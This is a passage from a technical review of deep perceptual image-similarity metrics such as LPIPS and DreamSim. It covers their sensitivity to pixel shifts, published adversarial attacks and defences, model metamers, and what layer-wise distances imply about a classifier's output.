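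Shifting an image can raise both distances in a comparison without changing their ranking, but it can still push a distance past a fixed cut-off. In the laboratory study by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, LPIPS crossed its threshold at less than a quarter of the shift that people notice. Shifts also affect results on the same-or-different test more than on the forced-choice test. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports that moving the original by two pixels lowered LPIPS's same-or-different score by about 7 points with equal weights and 3 points with learned weights. Two older formulas lost about 18 points. On the forced-choice test, LPIPS lost less than one point even at five pixels.

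The cause is aliasing, which occurs because networks skip positions. AlexNet's first kernels move four pixels at a time, so they cover different patches after the image shifts by one pixel. If the activations along a row are 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 and the next layer keeps every second one, that layer receives 0, 0, 0. After a one-pixel shift, it receives 4, 4, 4.

Anti-aliasing blurs the activations before the network skips any. Replacing each activation with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's turns the row in the example into 2, 2, 2, 2 (apart from its ends), so the next layer receives the same numbers before and after the shift. Shift-tolerant LPIPS adds this blur and shortens the first layer's step from four pixels to one. In the table, these changes reduce reversals at a one-pixel shift to a fifth and lower agreement with people by 0.17 points.

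A one-pixel step also makes the first layer calculate about sixteen times as many positions. Blur can hide real differences, as in the example, where it makes a striped row identical to a uniform row of 2s. When Ghildyal and Liu ranked their own shifted pairs by distance and compared the order with participants' answers, the AlexNet version's score improved only from 0.757 to 0.771, where 1 is a perfect order.

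A user can check whether misalignment caused a false alarm by shifting one image a pixel or two in each direction and recomputing the distance each time. If the distance falls steeply at some offset, misalignment caused most of the original distance.

### Raising the distance on purpose

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), by the same two researchers, describes a deliberate search for false alarms. They used the 12,227 BAPPS test items on which all five judges had picked the same version. A program altered the version that the metric rated as closer until the metric rated the other version as closer.

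The program used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search method for adversarial examples. At each step, PGD calculates how the distance depends on every colour value, then moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the distance. The researchers allowed 30 steps and a total change of at most 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is about 3.8 levels out of 255. They also tried changing a single pixel, using a search that needs only the metric's output.

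The table counts reversals only among items where the metric agreed with people before the attack.

| Metric | Agreed with people at first | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG-16 | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The changes that reversed the judgement of LPIPS with AlexNet had an average root-mean-square size of 1.3 levels. The researchers called them imperceptible based on their own inspection, without testing them on a panel of viewers. That claim is weaker for changes to a single pixel. In one example, the root-mean-square change was 1.38 levels over the whole patch, which corresponds to moving all three colours of one pixel by about 88 levels.

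The table includes L2 even though it has no hidden weakness for an attack to exploit. By the triangle inequality, a change of two levels can raise a root-mean-square distance by at most two levels, so a small change reverses an L2 ranking only when the two versions were already almost tied. The LPIPS rankings started much further from a tie, with the two AlexNet distances differing by 0.169 on average, but the search still reversed most of them.

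The results also depend on the test images. A second collection, PieAPP, was limited to items on which more than 85 per cent of people agreed. On these, PGD reversed 73 per cent of LPIPS rankings at 256 pixels square, 6 per cent of L2 rankings and 4 per cent of DISTS rankings. On a third collection, of compressed photographs, it reversed nearly all the LPIPS rankings, but also at least 80 per cent of the L2 rankings.

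In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) measured how far a small change to a photograph can raise the LPIPS distance by searching for the largest distance within a small L2 limit. The distance between a photograph and its barely altered copy reached 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the collection with VGG-16, and 1.74 times with SqueezeNet.

Newer metrics can be even more fragile. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim on the forced-choice dataset it was trained on, altering only the original image and not the two versions compared with it. Their paper, *LipSim*, also proposes a metric with a provable limit on its sensitivity.

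| L2 size of the change | DreamSim's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| None | 96.16% |
| 0.5 | 46.27% |
| 1.0 | 16.66% |
| 2.0 | 0.93% |

Under the larger attacks, DreamSim did far worse than random guessing. On an image 224 pixels square with values from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each value by a third of one level out of 255. Saving the file could round much of that away. A change with a norm of 2.0 shifts each value by about 1.3 levels and would largely survive saving.

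DreamSim combines three networks, including DINO and CLIP, but the combination gave little protection. At an L2 size of 0.5, a metric built on DINO alone still agreed with people 82 per cent of the time, while one built on CLIP alone agreed only 30 per cent of the time. In a separate test, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 photographs to shift DreamSim's internal representation as far as they could within an L2 limit of 1.0. The average distance between a photograph and its altered copy rose to about 0.6, a value DreamSim also gives to pictures of different things.

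The clearest sign of such a false alarm is a large distance together with a tiny pixel change. Another check is to compute the distance with a different network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* reports a test of this kind on 2,726 images whose pixels had been moved slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. Only 6 per cent of them also reversed the ranking by LPIPS with VGG-16, and 4 per cent reversed the ranking by L2. But after 20 further steps of PGD against AlexNet, the shares rose to 43 and 12 per cent, so two networks can agree and both be wrong.

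### Visible changes with a small distance

Kettunen and colleagues also searched for misses. They took a source photograph a, added slight noise to it, and recorded the LPIPS distance ε between the two. A program then looked for an image x as close as possible in pixels to an unrelated target photograph b, without exceeding that distance from the source:

minimise ‖x − b‖² subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε

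If LPIPS matched human vision, x could never look much worse than the noisy copy. Across 30 photographs, the search moved x about 16 times as far from the source in L2 as the noise had with VGG-16, and about 15 times as far with SqueezeNet. Kettunen and colleagues describe the results as wildly different from the source. A cut-off that accepted the slight noise would accept these images too.

Misses and false alarms have a common explanation in the shape of the distance around an image. For a small pixel change v, the squared form of LPIPS is approximately

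d(x, x + v) ≈ ½ vᵀHv

where H is the table of second derivatives. In an image of two pixels, this might come to 100v₁² + 0.01v₂². A distance of 0.01 then corresponds to a change of 0.01 in the first pixel or a change of 1, from black to white, in the second. The first direction is steep and produces false alarms. The second is nearly flat and produces misses.

In real images, the steep and flat directions are patterns across many pixels. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that the curvature of LPIPS in its steepest direction is about 112 million times its curvature in the flattest. Distance grows with the square of the change, so a change in the flattest direction can be about 10,000 times as large as one in the steepest for the same distance. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small changes, but the estimate fits what the searches found.

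The flat directions can matter even when nobody is trying to make the metric miss a change. In another experiment, Kettunen and colleagues took ten copies of one photograph, each with different random noise, and searched for the image with the smallest total squared LPIPS distance to all ten. Using L2 distance instead gives the plain average of the copies, in which the noise cancels. The LPIPS solution looked even less like the ten copies than the average did.

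An attacker can also add a faint pattern to a visibly distorted image to lower its measured distance from the original. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* also tests the opposite of its main attack, using PGD to alter the version people had judged less similar to the original and reduce its LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet. This reversed 59.9 per cent of the rankings, with changes averaging 1.27 levels.

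### Inverted, moved and stained pictures

Sjögren, Grund Pihlgren and colleagues, in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, edited images by hand instead of using a search to find the edits. Most tests compared a picture with an edited copy and with seven unrelated images, six of flat colour and one of random noise. A metric passed if it rated the edited copy as closer to the original than all seven unrelated images were. The table shows how many tests it passed when the activations were not scaled to unit length.

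| Edit | Pixel-wise | SqueezeNet | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white swapped | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Picture rotated | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Object moved | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Background stained | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

When an object moved, every network gave at least one unrelated image a smaller distance than it gave the edited copy. Viewers can see that the object has moved, so this is not strictly a false alarm, but the distance is too large in the same way. This happens because the metric compares activations position by position.

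The networks did well on swapped black and white because many channels respond to a line or a shape whichever side is dark, so their activations hardly change. This helps in a test of overall similarity, but it could lead a test of imperceptibility to miss a change that anyone can see. However, passing the similarity test does not show that the distance was below any particular cut-off.

For the stains, the comparison image had the original clean background but a different object. Every network did poorly here when its activations were scaled to unit length, as in LPIPS, although the scaling helped with rotation. This is probably because a plain background produces weak activations, which normalisation magnifies, so a few stains outweigh the object. The same effect may explain a surprisingly large distance for a picture with a lot of plain background.

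Sjögren and colleagues also tried averaging each channel over the whole image before comparing. This passed all five tests with moved objects and at least 28 of 30 rotations, and raised AlexNet's forced-choice score on BAPPS from 68.9 to 69.6 per cent. But it passed only one to three of the five stain tests. It is also a poor measure of imperceptibility, because an object can move across the picture without changing the averages much.

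### The changes that layers react to most and least

A stricter test asks which changes a network layer reacts to most and least, and then shows exactly those changes to people. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, did this for VGG-16. If f(x) is the list of activations at a layer and A is the table of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, a small change v moves the activations by about Av. The squared movement is

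‖Av‖² = vᵀ(AᵀA)v

Among all changes with the same L2 norm, the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue moves the activations most, and the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue moves them least. If people's vision worked like the layer with a constant amount of noise, they would begin to notice a change along an eigenvector at a size proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue 10,000 times larger would mean a threshold 100 times smaller.

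Berardino and colleagues calculated these extreme changes for six layers and six photographs. Ten observers saw the original and the altered image for one second each and chose the more distorted of the two, with 120 trials per change. The threshold was the strength at which they chose correctly 75 per cent of the time. A layer that resembles human vision should give a large gap between the thresholds for its two extreme changes.

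Early layers gave a larger gap than deep ones. In deeper layers, the changes that moved the activations most were easier for people to see, as they should be, but in general so were the changes that moved them least. The deep layers therefore barely responded to some changes that people could easily see. LPIPS also includes early layers, so it may register changes that the later ones miss.

Fitting a measure to human ratings did not remove the problem. Berardino and colleagues trained three models on ratings of distorted photographs: an ordinary four-layer convolutional network, a version of VGG-16 with one weight for each of its 13 convolutional layers, and a model of early visual processing with only 12 adjustable parameters. Their predictions correlated with held-out human ratings at 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 respectively. But in a second experiment, with 19 observers, each model was tested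 on the changes it predicted would be most and least visible, and the 12-parameter model's predictions were far better than those of the other two. The weighted VGG-16 did slightly worse than some of its own early layers used alone.

The weighted VGG-16 is related to LPIPS, but it does not normalise activations or weight individual channels. Its failure still shows that a model can correlate well on a standard set of distortions and make bad errors elsewhere. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that comparing models by their most extreme changes cannot separate two models that share those changes but differ in the ones between.

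### Model metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activations as another input at a chosen layer of a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made such images for ten object-recognition networks.

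They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until the activations at one layer matched those of a photograph. They kept a result only if the match was far better than between random pairs of photographs and the network gave the generated image the same label as the original photograph. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

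Metamers from early layers looked much like the photographs. People recognised fewer of them with each later stage, and at the last stages their accuracy was close to chance. Many of those images looked like noise to people, although the network still confidently assigned them to the original photograph's category. Networks trained without labels had the same weakness. A person who can't recognise the object can tell the image from the photograph, so a distance computed only at a late layer would have failed to detect a large change.

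LPIPS has some protection against metamers. Two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, but they generally still differ at earlier layers, which LPIPS also compares. Metamers are a more direct threat to DreamSim and other metrics that compare only a network's final representation.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences peculiar to it, beyond those its task requires it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but switching between several networks every few steps and matching them all could produce natural-looking, recognisable images. Measuring with several networks should therefore reduce misses, though a recognisable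 image can still look very different from the original.

A practical sign that LPIPS has missed a visible change is a pixel norm much larger than that of ordinary noise with the same LPIPS distance. In the search by Kettunen and colleagues, it was about 16 times as large. Shifts that viewers don't notice also produce a high ratio, so the ratio isn't a sufficient test, but it can help users choose which pairs in a large collection to inspect first. It won't catch whole-image dimming that a simplified network doesn't detect if the pixel change is faint enough, so a sample of the other pairs also needs checking.

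### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS as a repair. It averages the distance over many runs, each of which applies the same random transformation to both images. The transformation may shift the images by up to seven pixels, flip them, swap rows and columns, shuffle the three colours, darken each colour or shrink the picture. A change that exploits one exact arrangement of pixels will usually fail after some of these. E-LPIPS also compares every convolutional layer and the pixels themselves, replaces max pooling with averages, and switches off a random 1 per cent of the units.

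The attacks used to test E-LPIPS were designed around its defence. They calculated gradients through the random transformations, a method that had already defeated similar defences for classifiers. In the search for misses, the image moved 3.0 times as far as the noisy copy under E-LPIPS, compared with 16.2 times under LPIPS. In the search for false alarms, the E-LPIPS distance reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, compared with 3.12 times for LPIPS.

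Both figures are large improvements, but neither is small. A distance of 0.63 on that scale is still far too high for a copy that looks nearly the same. When Kettunen and colleagues added the ingredients one after another, the movement in the search for misses fell from 16.3 to 14.5 with the changes to the layers and pooling, then to 10.8 with shifts and flips, 6.3 with colours, 4.6 with sizes and 3.0 with the random switching.

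Agreement with people on BAPPS stayed about as high, at 69.16 per cent, which is between the scores of the VGG-16 and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS. One evaluation takes about 10 per cent longer than LPIPS with VGG-16, but a precise distance needs an average over at least 300 evaluations, so it takes about 330 times as long.

E-LPIPS is still sensitive to shifts. In the test by Ghildyal and Liu, it reversed 5.84 per cent of its rankings after a one-pixel shift, twice as many as LPIPS. E-LPIPS applies the same transformation to both images, so an offset between them remains. The reversal rate hardly changed at two or three pixels, which suggests that random variation in the estimate caused many of the reversals.

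### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, a standard defence for classifiers, means training a network on altered images. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied it to the channel weights of LPIPS with AlexNet, leaving the underlying network unchanged. During training, a search altered one of the two versions in each forced choice to produce the wrong answer, and the program then adjusted the weights to restore the right one.

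Averaged over the six parts of BAPPS, agreement with people on unaltered images fell slightly, from 69.8 to 69.2 per cent. Agreement under an attack on that same version, within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, rose from 59.9 to 62.4 per cent. The gain is small, plausibly because weights can reduce a vulnerable channel's influence but can't stop its activations from changing.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched directly for image changes that produce large distances within an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Nearly every photograph had an altered copy with an LPIPS above 0.5, while R-LPIPS stayed well below 0.5 even when the search targeted R-LPIPS itself. But the 0.5 cut-off comes from root-form distances, and the distances here are weighted and squared. Lower values on a different scale are also weak evidence of robustness unless ordinary visible changes keep their usual values.

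In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested R-LPIPS with a stronger attack, which used a 100-step search to alter the original image within a limit of 4/255. Under this attack, R-LPIPS gave the right answer on only 7.0 per cent of BAPPS items.

Their own repair retrains the whole network. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and it turns an image into a single list of numbers, φ(x). Croce and colleagues compare two images by the angle between their lists, without using the layers in between. One of their training methods keeps a copy of the original network, φ₀, searches for the change δ that moves the list farthest, and reduces

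‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

for changes of up to 4/255. A second method uses image labels. The table compares results on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, the larger synthetic images that DreamSim learned from.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
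| Robust CLIP, trained without labels | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, trained with labels | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Adversarial training improved the metrics' agreement with people even on unaltered images, although it usually lowers a classifier's accuracy and did so when Croce and colleagues used the same networks to label pictures. The attack results are credible because the team attacked each metric using its own gradients, confirmed that more steps made little difference, and tried a search that uses no gradients in case the training had only made the gradients useless to an attacker.

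On BAPPS, however, the best of these results is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. BAPPS tests low-level differences such as blur and noise, which are more relevant to imperceptibility than the differences of pose, colour and number in NIGHTS. Robust CLIP is therefore much better at measuring whether two pictures show similar things than whether a viewer can tell them apart.

The training may also create misses. It teaches the network to give the same answer for any change up to 4/255, but participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues judged 11 per cent of pairs at that limit to be different. A result from Croce and colleagues suggests otherwise. They started from a grey image and searched for a picture with nearly the same list of numbers as a photograph. The search produced meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP and a picture with the right content with robust CLIP.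 *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which reviews the earlier metamer experiments, likewise notes that adversarial training improved recognition more than other methods did, but did not close the gap with people.

Shift-tolerant LPIPS was not designed to resist attacks, and it mostly doesn't. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, PGD reversed 48 per cent of its rankings on PieAPP at 256 pixels square, compared with 73 per cent for LPIPS. On the compressed photographs, PGD reversed at least 99.7 per cent.

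### Ordinary edits and optimised changes

The size of the error depends most on where the change came from. On 64×64-pixel patches, a one-pixel shift reversed about 7 per cent of LPIPS rankings, while PGD reversed 78 per cent. This comparison favours LPIPS, because the PGD test used only items on which people were unanimous, and those are harder to reverse by accident.

A calibrated LPIPS distance is useful evidence for compression, noise, small movements and similar edits, and a user can estimate its errors by testing viewers. That estimate no longer applies once a program has adjusted the image to obtain a particular distance, because the program searches for exactly those images on which LPIPS and people disagree, however rare they are among ordinary edits.

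A program can exploit errors in LPIPS without being designed to attack it. A search for adversarial examples may use LPIPS to limit how far an image can change, as PPGD and LPA do, and will then drift towards visible changes that LPIPS underrates. An image-restoration network may use LPIPS as its training target. Kettunen and colleagues found that this sometimes produced strange results with certain network designs, which they never saw with E-LPIPS. Choosing the image with the lowest LPIPS distance from a thousand candidates has a similar but weaker effect, because it favours images whose distance is too low.

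Anyone who reports an LPIPS distance should say whether the method that made the image used LPIPS or a closely related metric at any stage. If it did, a better check is a second metric that the method did not use, preferably one built on a different kind of network. Attacks on one network can also work on another, so a claim that people would not notice the change still has to be tested with viewers. They should see the optimised images, not ordinary edits with the same score.

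## What a small distance says about the network's output

A small layer-wise distance alone does not show that the network's output barely changed. The calculation discards the length of each activation vector and averages over positions, and either step can hide a change that alters the output.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a limit on the distance self-bounded when the classifier under test also measures the distance, and externally bounded when a different network does. A small distance supports a stronger inference about the classifier's output in the self-bounded case, because the classifier computes that output from the same activations that the distance compares.

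### Discarding length

AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 compute their outputs from the activations of the last compared layer alone, so two images with the same activations there produce the same output. But LPIPS compares normalised activations, which can match even when the original activations differ.

For example, in the simplified network without biases, dimming a picture to a tenth of its brightness turns activations of (3, 4) into (0.3, 0.4) and leaves the distance at zero. Suppose the classifier adds the two activations and outputs "yes" if the sum is above 2. The sum falls from 7 to 0.7, so the output changes from "yes" to "no".

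The answer changes because the score of 2 stays fixed while the activations shrink. Suppose instead that every score is a weighted sum of activations with no constant added, and the classifier picks the highest. It would keep its label if all the activations shrank by the same factor, but could change it if they shrank unevenly. For example, let the "cat" score be the average of channel 1 over two positions and the "dog" score the average of channel 2. If the activations are (4, 0) at the first position and (0, 3) at the second, the scores are 2 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", so the label is "cat". Halving the activations at the first position to (2, 0) lowers the "cat" score to 1 and changes the label to "dog", although the distance is again zero.

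Length carries information in trained networks. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) examines embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network outputs to represent whole images. When SimCLR and SimSiam were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, their embeddings were slightly shorter on average for new CIFAR-10 photographs than for the training ones, and much shorter for CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of objects. Length reflected how familiar the images were, even though training compared embeddings only by angle.

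*Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether adding dots to simple patterns made them easier for networks to tell apart. The extra dots often helped when the difference between patterns was measured by Euclidean distance in the last layer. They helped less when it was measured by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and they made some patterns harder to tell apart.

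Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can also agree. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) moved handwritten digits around an image and compared both measures with the change in classification accuracy. The two gave much the same information. A digit keeps its contrast when it moves, so this test probably changed the lengths of the activation vectors less than dimming would.

### The scale of each channel

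The angle between two activation vectors also depends on the scale of each channel, which can change without affecting the output. In AlexNet or VGG-16, multiplying one kernel and its bias by ten makes that channel's activations ten times larger. Dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by ten cancels the effect, so the network's output stays the same for every image.

The distance still changes. If the activations at a position go from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the squared normalised difference is 0.08. With the second channel ten times larger, they go from (3, 40) to (4, 30), and the squared difference is 0.0033. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore give distances that differ by a factor of 24.

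In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) derived a similar result for linear models. They showed that the cosine similarity of learned embeddings can be arbitrary. In some models it is not unique, and in others it depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Their proofs do not cover deep networks, but they expect the several kinds of regularisation used there to have unintended effects on cosine similarity too.

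### Averaging over positions

Averaging can hide a large change at one position. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, AlexNet's last three convolutional layers each have 13 × 13 = 169 positions. The squared normalised difference at a position is at most 2, so one position adds at most 2/169 to the squared form. If nothing else changes, the root form is at most √(2/169) = 0.109, less than half the smallest limit that Laidlaw and colleagues tested on viewers.

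A change at one position can be enough to change an output. Suppose channel 1 responds to a bird's beak, and a detector outputs "bird" if that channel exceeds 0.5 anywhere. If 168 positions stay at (0, 1) and one goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the output changes to "bird". AlexNet can learn a rule of this kind because the first fully connected layer after its convolutional layers has separate weights for each part of the picture.

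A root-form limit of 0.5 allows a squared distance of 0.25. If all of that distance came from one layer with 169 positions, 21 positions could change completely, or about an eighth of the picture. In practice the other layers would contribute some of the distance, because an edit that changes one layer usually changes the layers before it too.

Taking the largest difference over positions instead of the average would prevent dilution, but it would also make the distance depend on whichever position had the weakest activations, since normalisation magnifies small changes there.

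### Restoring the length

Adding the lengths back gives the size of the raw difference, meaning the difference between the activations before normalisation. Let a and b be the activations at one position for the two images, with lengths r and s and an angle θ between them. Then

‖a − b‖² = r² + s² − 2rs cos θ = (r − s)² + 2rs(1 − cos θ)

The squared normalised difference is 2(1 − cos θ), so

‖a − b‖² = (r − s)² + rs‖â − b̂‖²

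where â and b̂ are the normalised activations. LPIPS measures only ‖â − b̂‖². It omits the change in length, (r − s)², and the factor rs, which makes the same change of angle matter more where activations are strong.

The raw difference limits how far a linear output layer can move. Such a layer multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a bias. The bias is the same for both images and cancels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

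change in score ≤ ‖w‖ × √(Σₚ ‖aₚ − bₚ‖²)

where w lists the weights for all positions and channels. If this limit is smaller than the classification margin, the distance between the score and the point where the answer changes, the answer must stay the same.

In the classifier that compares a sum with 2, both weights are 1, so ‖w‖ = √2. The activations (3, 4) have a margin of 7 − 2 = 5.

| Altered activations | Squared normalised difference | Raw difference | Largest possible change in score | Actual change |
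|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.08 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

The altered copy with the larger distance is certain to keep its answer, while the one with a distance of zero loses it.

ResNet-50 ends in a linear layer of this kind. The network averages the last stage's activations over all positions, and the layer computes one score per label from that average. One label's lead over another can change by at most ‖v‖ times the root mean square of the raw differences, where v is the difference between the two labels' weights. Suppose, for example, that the lead is 5, ‖v‖ is 1.5, and the activation vector at every position has length 20 and a squared normalised difference of 0.01.

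- If the lengths fall to 18, the squared raw difference is 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. The lead can change by at most 1.5 × √7.6 = 4.1, so the label keeps its lead.
- If the lengths fall to 16, the squared raw difference is 16 + 3.2 = 19.2. The limit is then 6.6, so the label could change, though it need not.

This layer's distance is the same in both cases. The same check must succeed against every rival label to rule out any change of label.

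AlexNet and VGG-16 have three fully connected layers after the last layer that LPIPS compares. A limit on how much either network's output can change also requires a Lipschitz constant for those layers, which is the largest factor by which they can magnify a difference.

### When a different network measures the distance

An externally bounded distance also requires assuming that the measuring network and the classifier under test are sensitive to the same changes. Suppose every activation in the measuring network depends only on the sum of two pixels, and the classifier uses only their difference. Brightening one pixel by 0.1 and darkening the other by 0.1 leaves the measuring network's activations the same but changes that difference by 0.2. Restoring the lengths does not help, because the difference between the measuring network's raw activations is also zero.

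Laidlaw and colleagues test their classifiers with an external network, AlexNet, because it matches viewers' judgements best and provides the same standard for every classifier, whereas a self-bounded limit means something different for each one. These are reasons to prefer an external network for measuring visibility, but they do not make it a better guide to the classifier's output.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues tested how far two networks ignore the same changes. As in the work on model metamers, they adjusted random noise until a reference network's representation of it nearly matched that of a given photograph. They then gave the photograph and its match to a second network and compared that network's representations of the two. Their score is 1 if the second network also represents the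 matches the same way as the photographs. The worst-case score uses matches chosen to make the second network's representations of them differ as much as possible from those of the photographs.

The networks in the table are all ResNet-18s, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The second column compares how two networks represent the same ordinary photographs.

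| Reference network → second network | Similarity on ordinary photographs | Shared invariance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Ordinary → adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Adversarially trained → ordinary | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Two ordinary networks that differed only in their starting weights represented photographs almost identically but shared far fewer invariances. They gave the same label to only 35 to 52 per cent of the matched images. High similarity on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that one network can replace another.

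The score depends on which network is the reference. An ordinary network was a poor guide to what an adversarially trained one ignores, and this is usually the pairing when a standard AlexNet measures changes to an adversarially trained classifier's input images. Adversarial training did not guarantee agreement either, since networks trained by three different adversarial methods scored only about 0.5 with one another.

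These scores may understate the agreement on small edits, because the matched images began as noise and can be very far from the original photograph in pixels. The scores in the table also come from a single late layer, whereas LPIPS compares both early and late layers. When Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary networks layer by layer, early layers shared more invariances than late ones.

### When to use the distance instead of the output

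The simplest way to check whether a classifier's output changes between two images is to run it on both. This gives an exact result, whereas the margin calculation gives only a limit and needs the classifier's weights. Computing a self-bounded distance already requires nearly all the computation of running the classifier on both images. In PPGD, one run of the classifier supplies both the activations and the output, while an externally bounded search needs an extra run at each step.

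The comparison should include the scores as well as the label. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.51, the label may stay the same, but a slightly different edit could change it.

The distance can add information when the activations are also used for other tasks, such as finding similar pictures or training a new classifier. The shifted photographs in *Lost in Translation* often kept their label but retrieved a different picture. The raw difference is useful because it limits how much many outputs can change. If the averaged activations of two images differ by 2, no linear score whose weights have a norm of 1 can differ by more than 2, even if the score has not been trained yet. The normalised distance gives no such limit unless the lengths of the activation vectors are known.

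A distance can also help when a set of changes is too large to run the classifier on every member. A proof that the raw difference stays below some value throughout the set would limit the output for all of its changes. We can't infer anything about the rest of the set from a small distance on one pair, and searches find images that change the label within both self-bounded and externally bounded limits.

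### Similarity from parameter gradients

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines the similarity of two images by how much training on one would change the network's output for the other. Suppose someone adjusts a network's weights and biases slightly to raise its output for image x. If the output for x′ rises by a similar amount, the network can hardly distinguish the two images.

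For a network with a single output f, let ∇f(x) list how fast the output for x changes with each weight and bias. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x′)‖)

LPIPS compares two images by their activations. The same kind of comparison can be made with a different list for each image, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each parameter is raised. For a linear output w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b, where a₁ and a₂ are activations, the list is (a₁, a₂, 1), because raising w₁ or w₂ slightly changes the output in proportion to a₁ or a₂, and raising b changes it by the same amount for every image.

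With the constant 1 from the bias appended, the activations (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) become the lists (3, 4, 1) and (0.3, 0.4, 1). The similarity of these lists is 3.5/(√26 × √1.25) = 0.61, although the cosine between the activations themselves is 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 25/26 = 0.96. The constant preserves information about scale that normalisation would otherwise remove, which is why Charpiat and colleagues could prove that, for networks with a standard output layer, a similarity of exactly 1 means that the two outputs are equal.

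Their similarity also depends on how much each activation affects the output. Without shared weights, it is a sum of products of the two images' activations, each multiplied by the effect that the units using that activation have on the output for both images. An activation with no effect on the output adds nothing to this sum, but LPIPS still counts it because its channel weights are the same for every image and do not depend on the classifier's output.

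Similarities slightly below 1 also limit the output, under mild conditions:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C√(2(1 − k(x, x′)))

The constant C depends on the network, so the formula gives a usable limit only if C is known.

The method has its own drawbacks. Because a convolutional layer applies each kernel at every position, the similarity compares totals over positions, and an object can move without changing those totals much. LPIPS would detect the move. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, the method needs a table of a million numbers for each pair of images, although Charpiat and colleagues suggest reducing it to one score for the correct label against the rest. Rescaling a channel also changes the similarity. They note that using the natural gradient instead would remove this dependence.

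Charpiat and colleagues tested their measure on a simple network that learned to draw a sine wave. The estimated number of inputs that the network treated as similar fell in proportion as the wave's frequency rose. This was expected, because a faster wave requires the network to distinguish inputs that are closer together. They also looked for similar areas using a network that aligns maps with satellite images. For one residential area, their measure found similar neighbourhoods, while a distance between activations found matches that made no sense to them. This is only one example, so it does not show how often either method succeeds.

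### Invariance over a set of transformations

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, measure how an activation responds to a set of edits, such as 25 rotations. They divide the activation's variance across edits of the same image by its variance across different images with the same edit. A ratio of 0 means the edits don't change the activation, and a ratio of 1 means they change it as much as switching to another image does.

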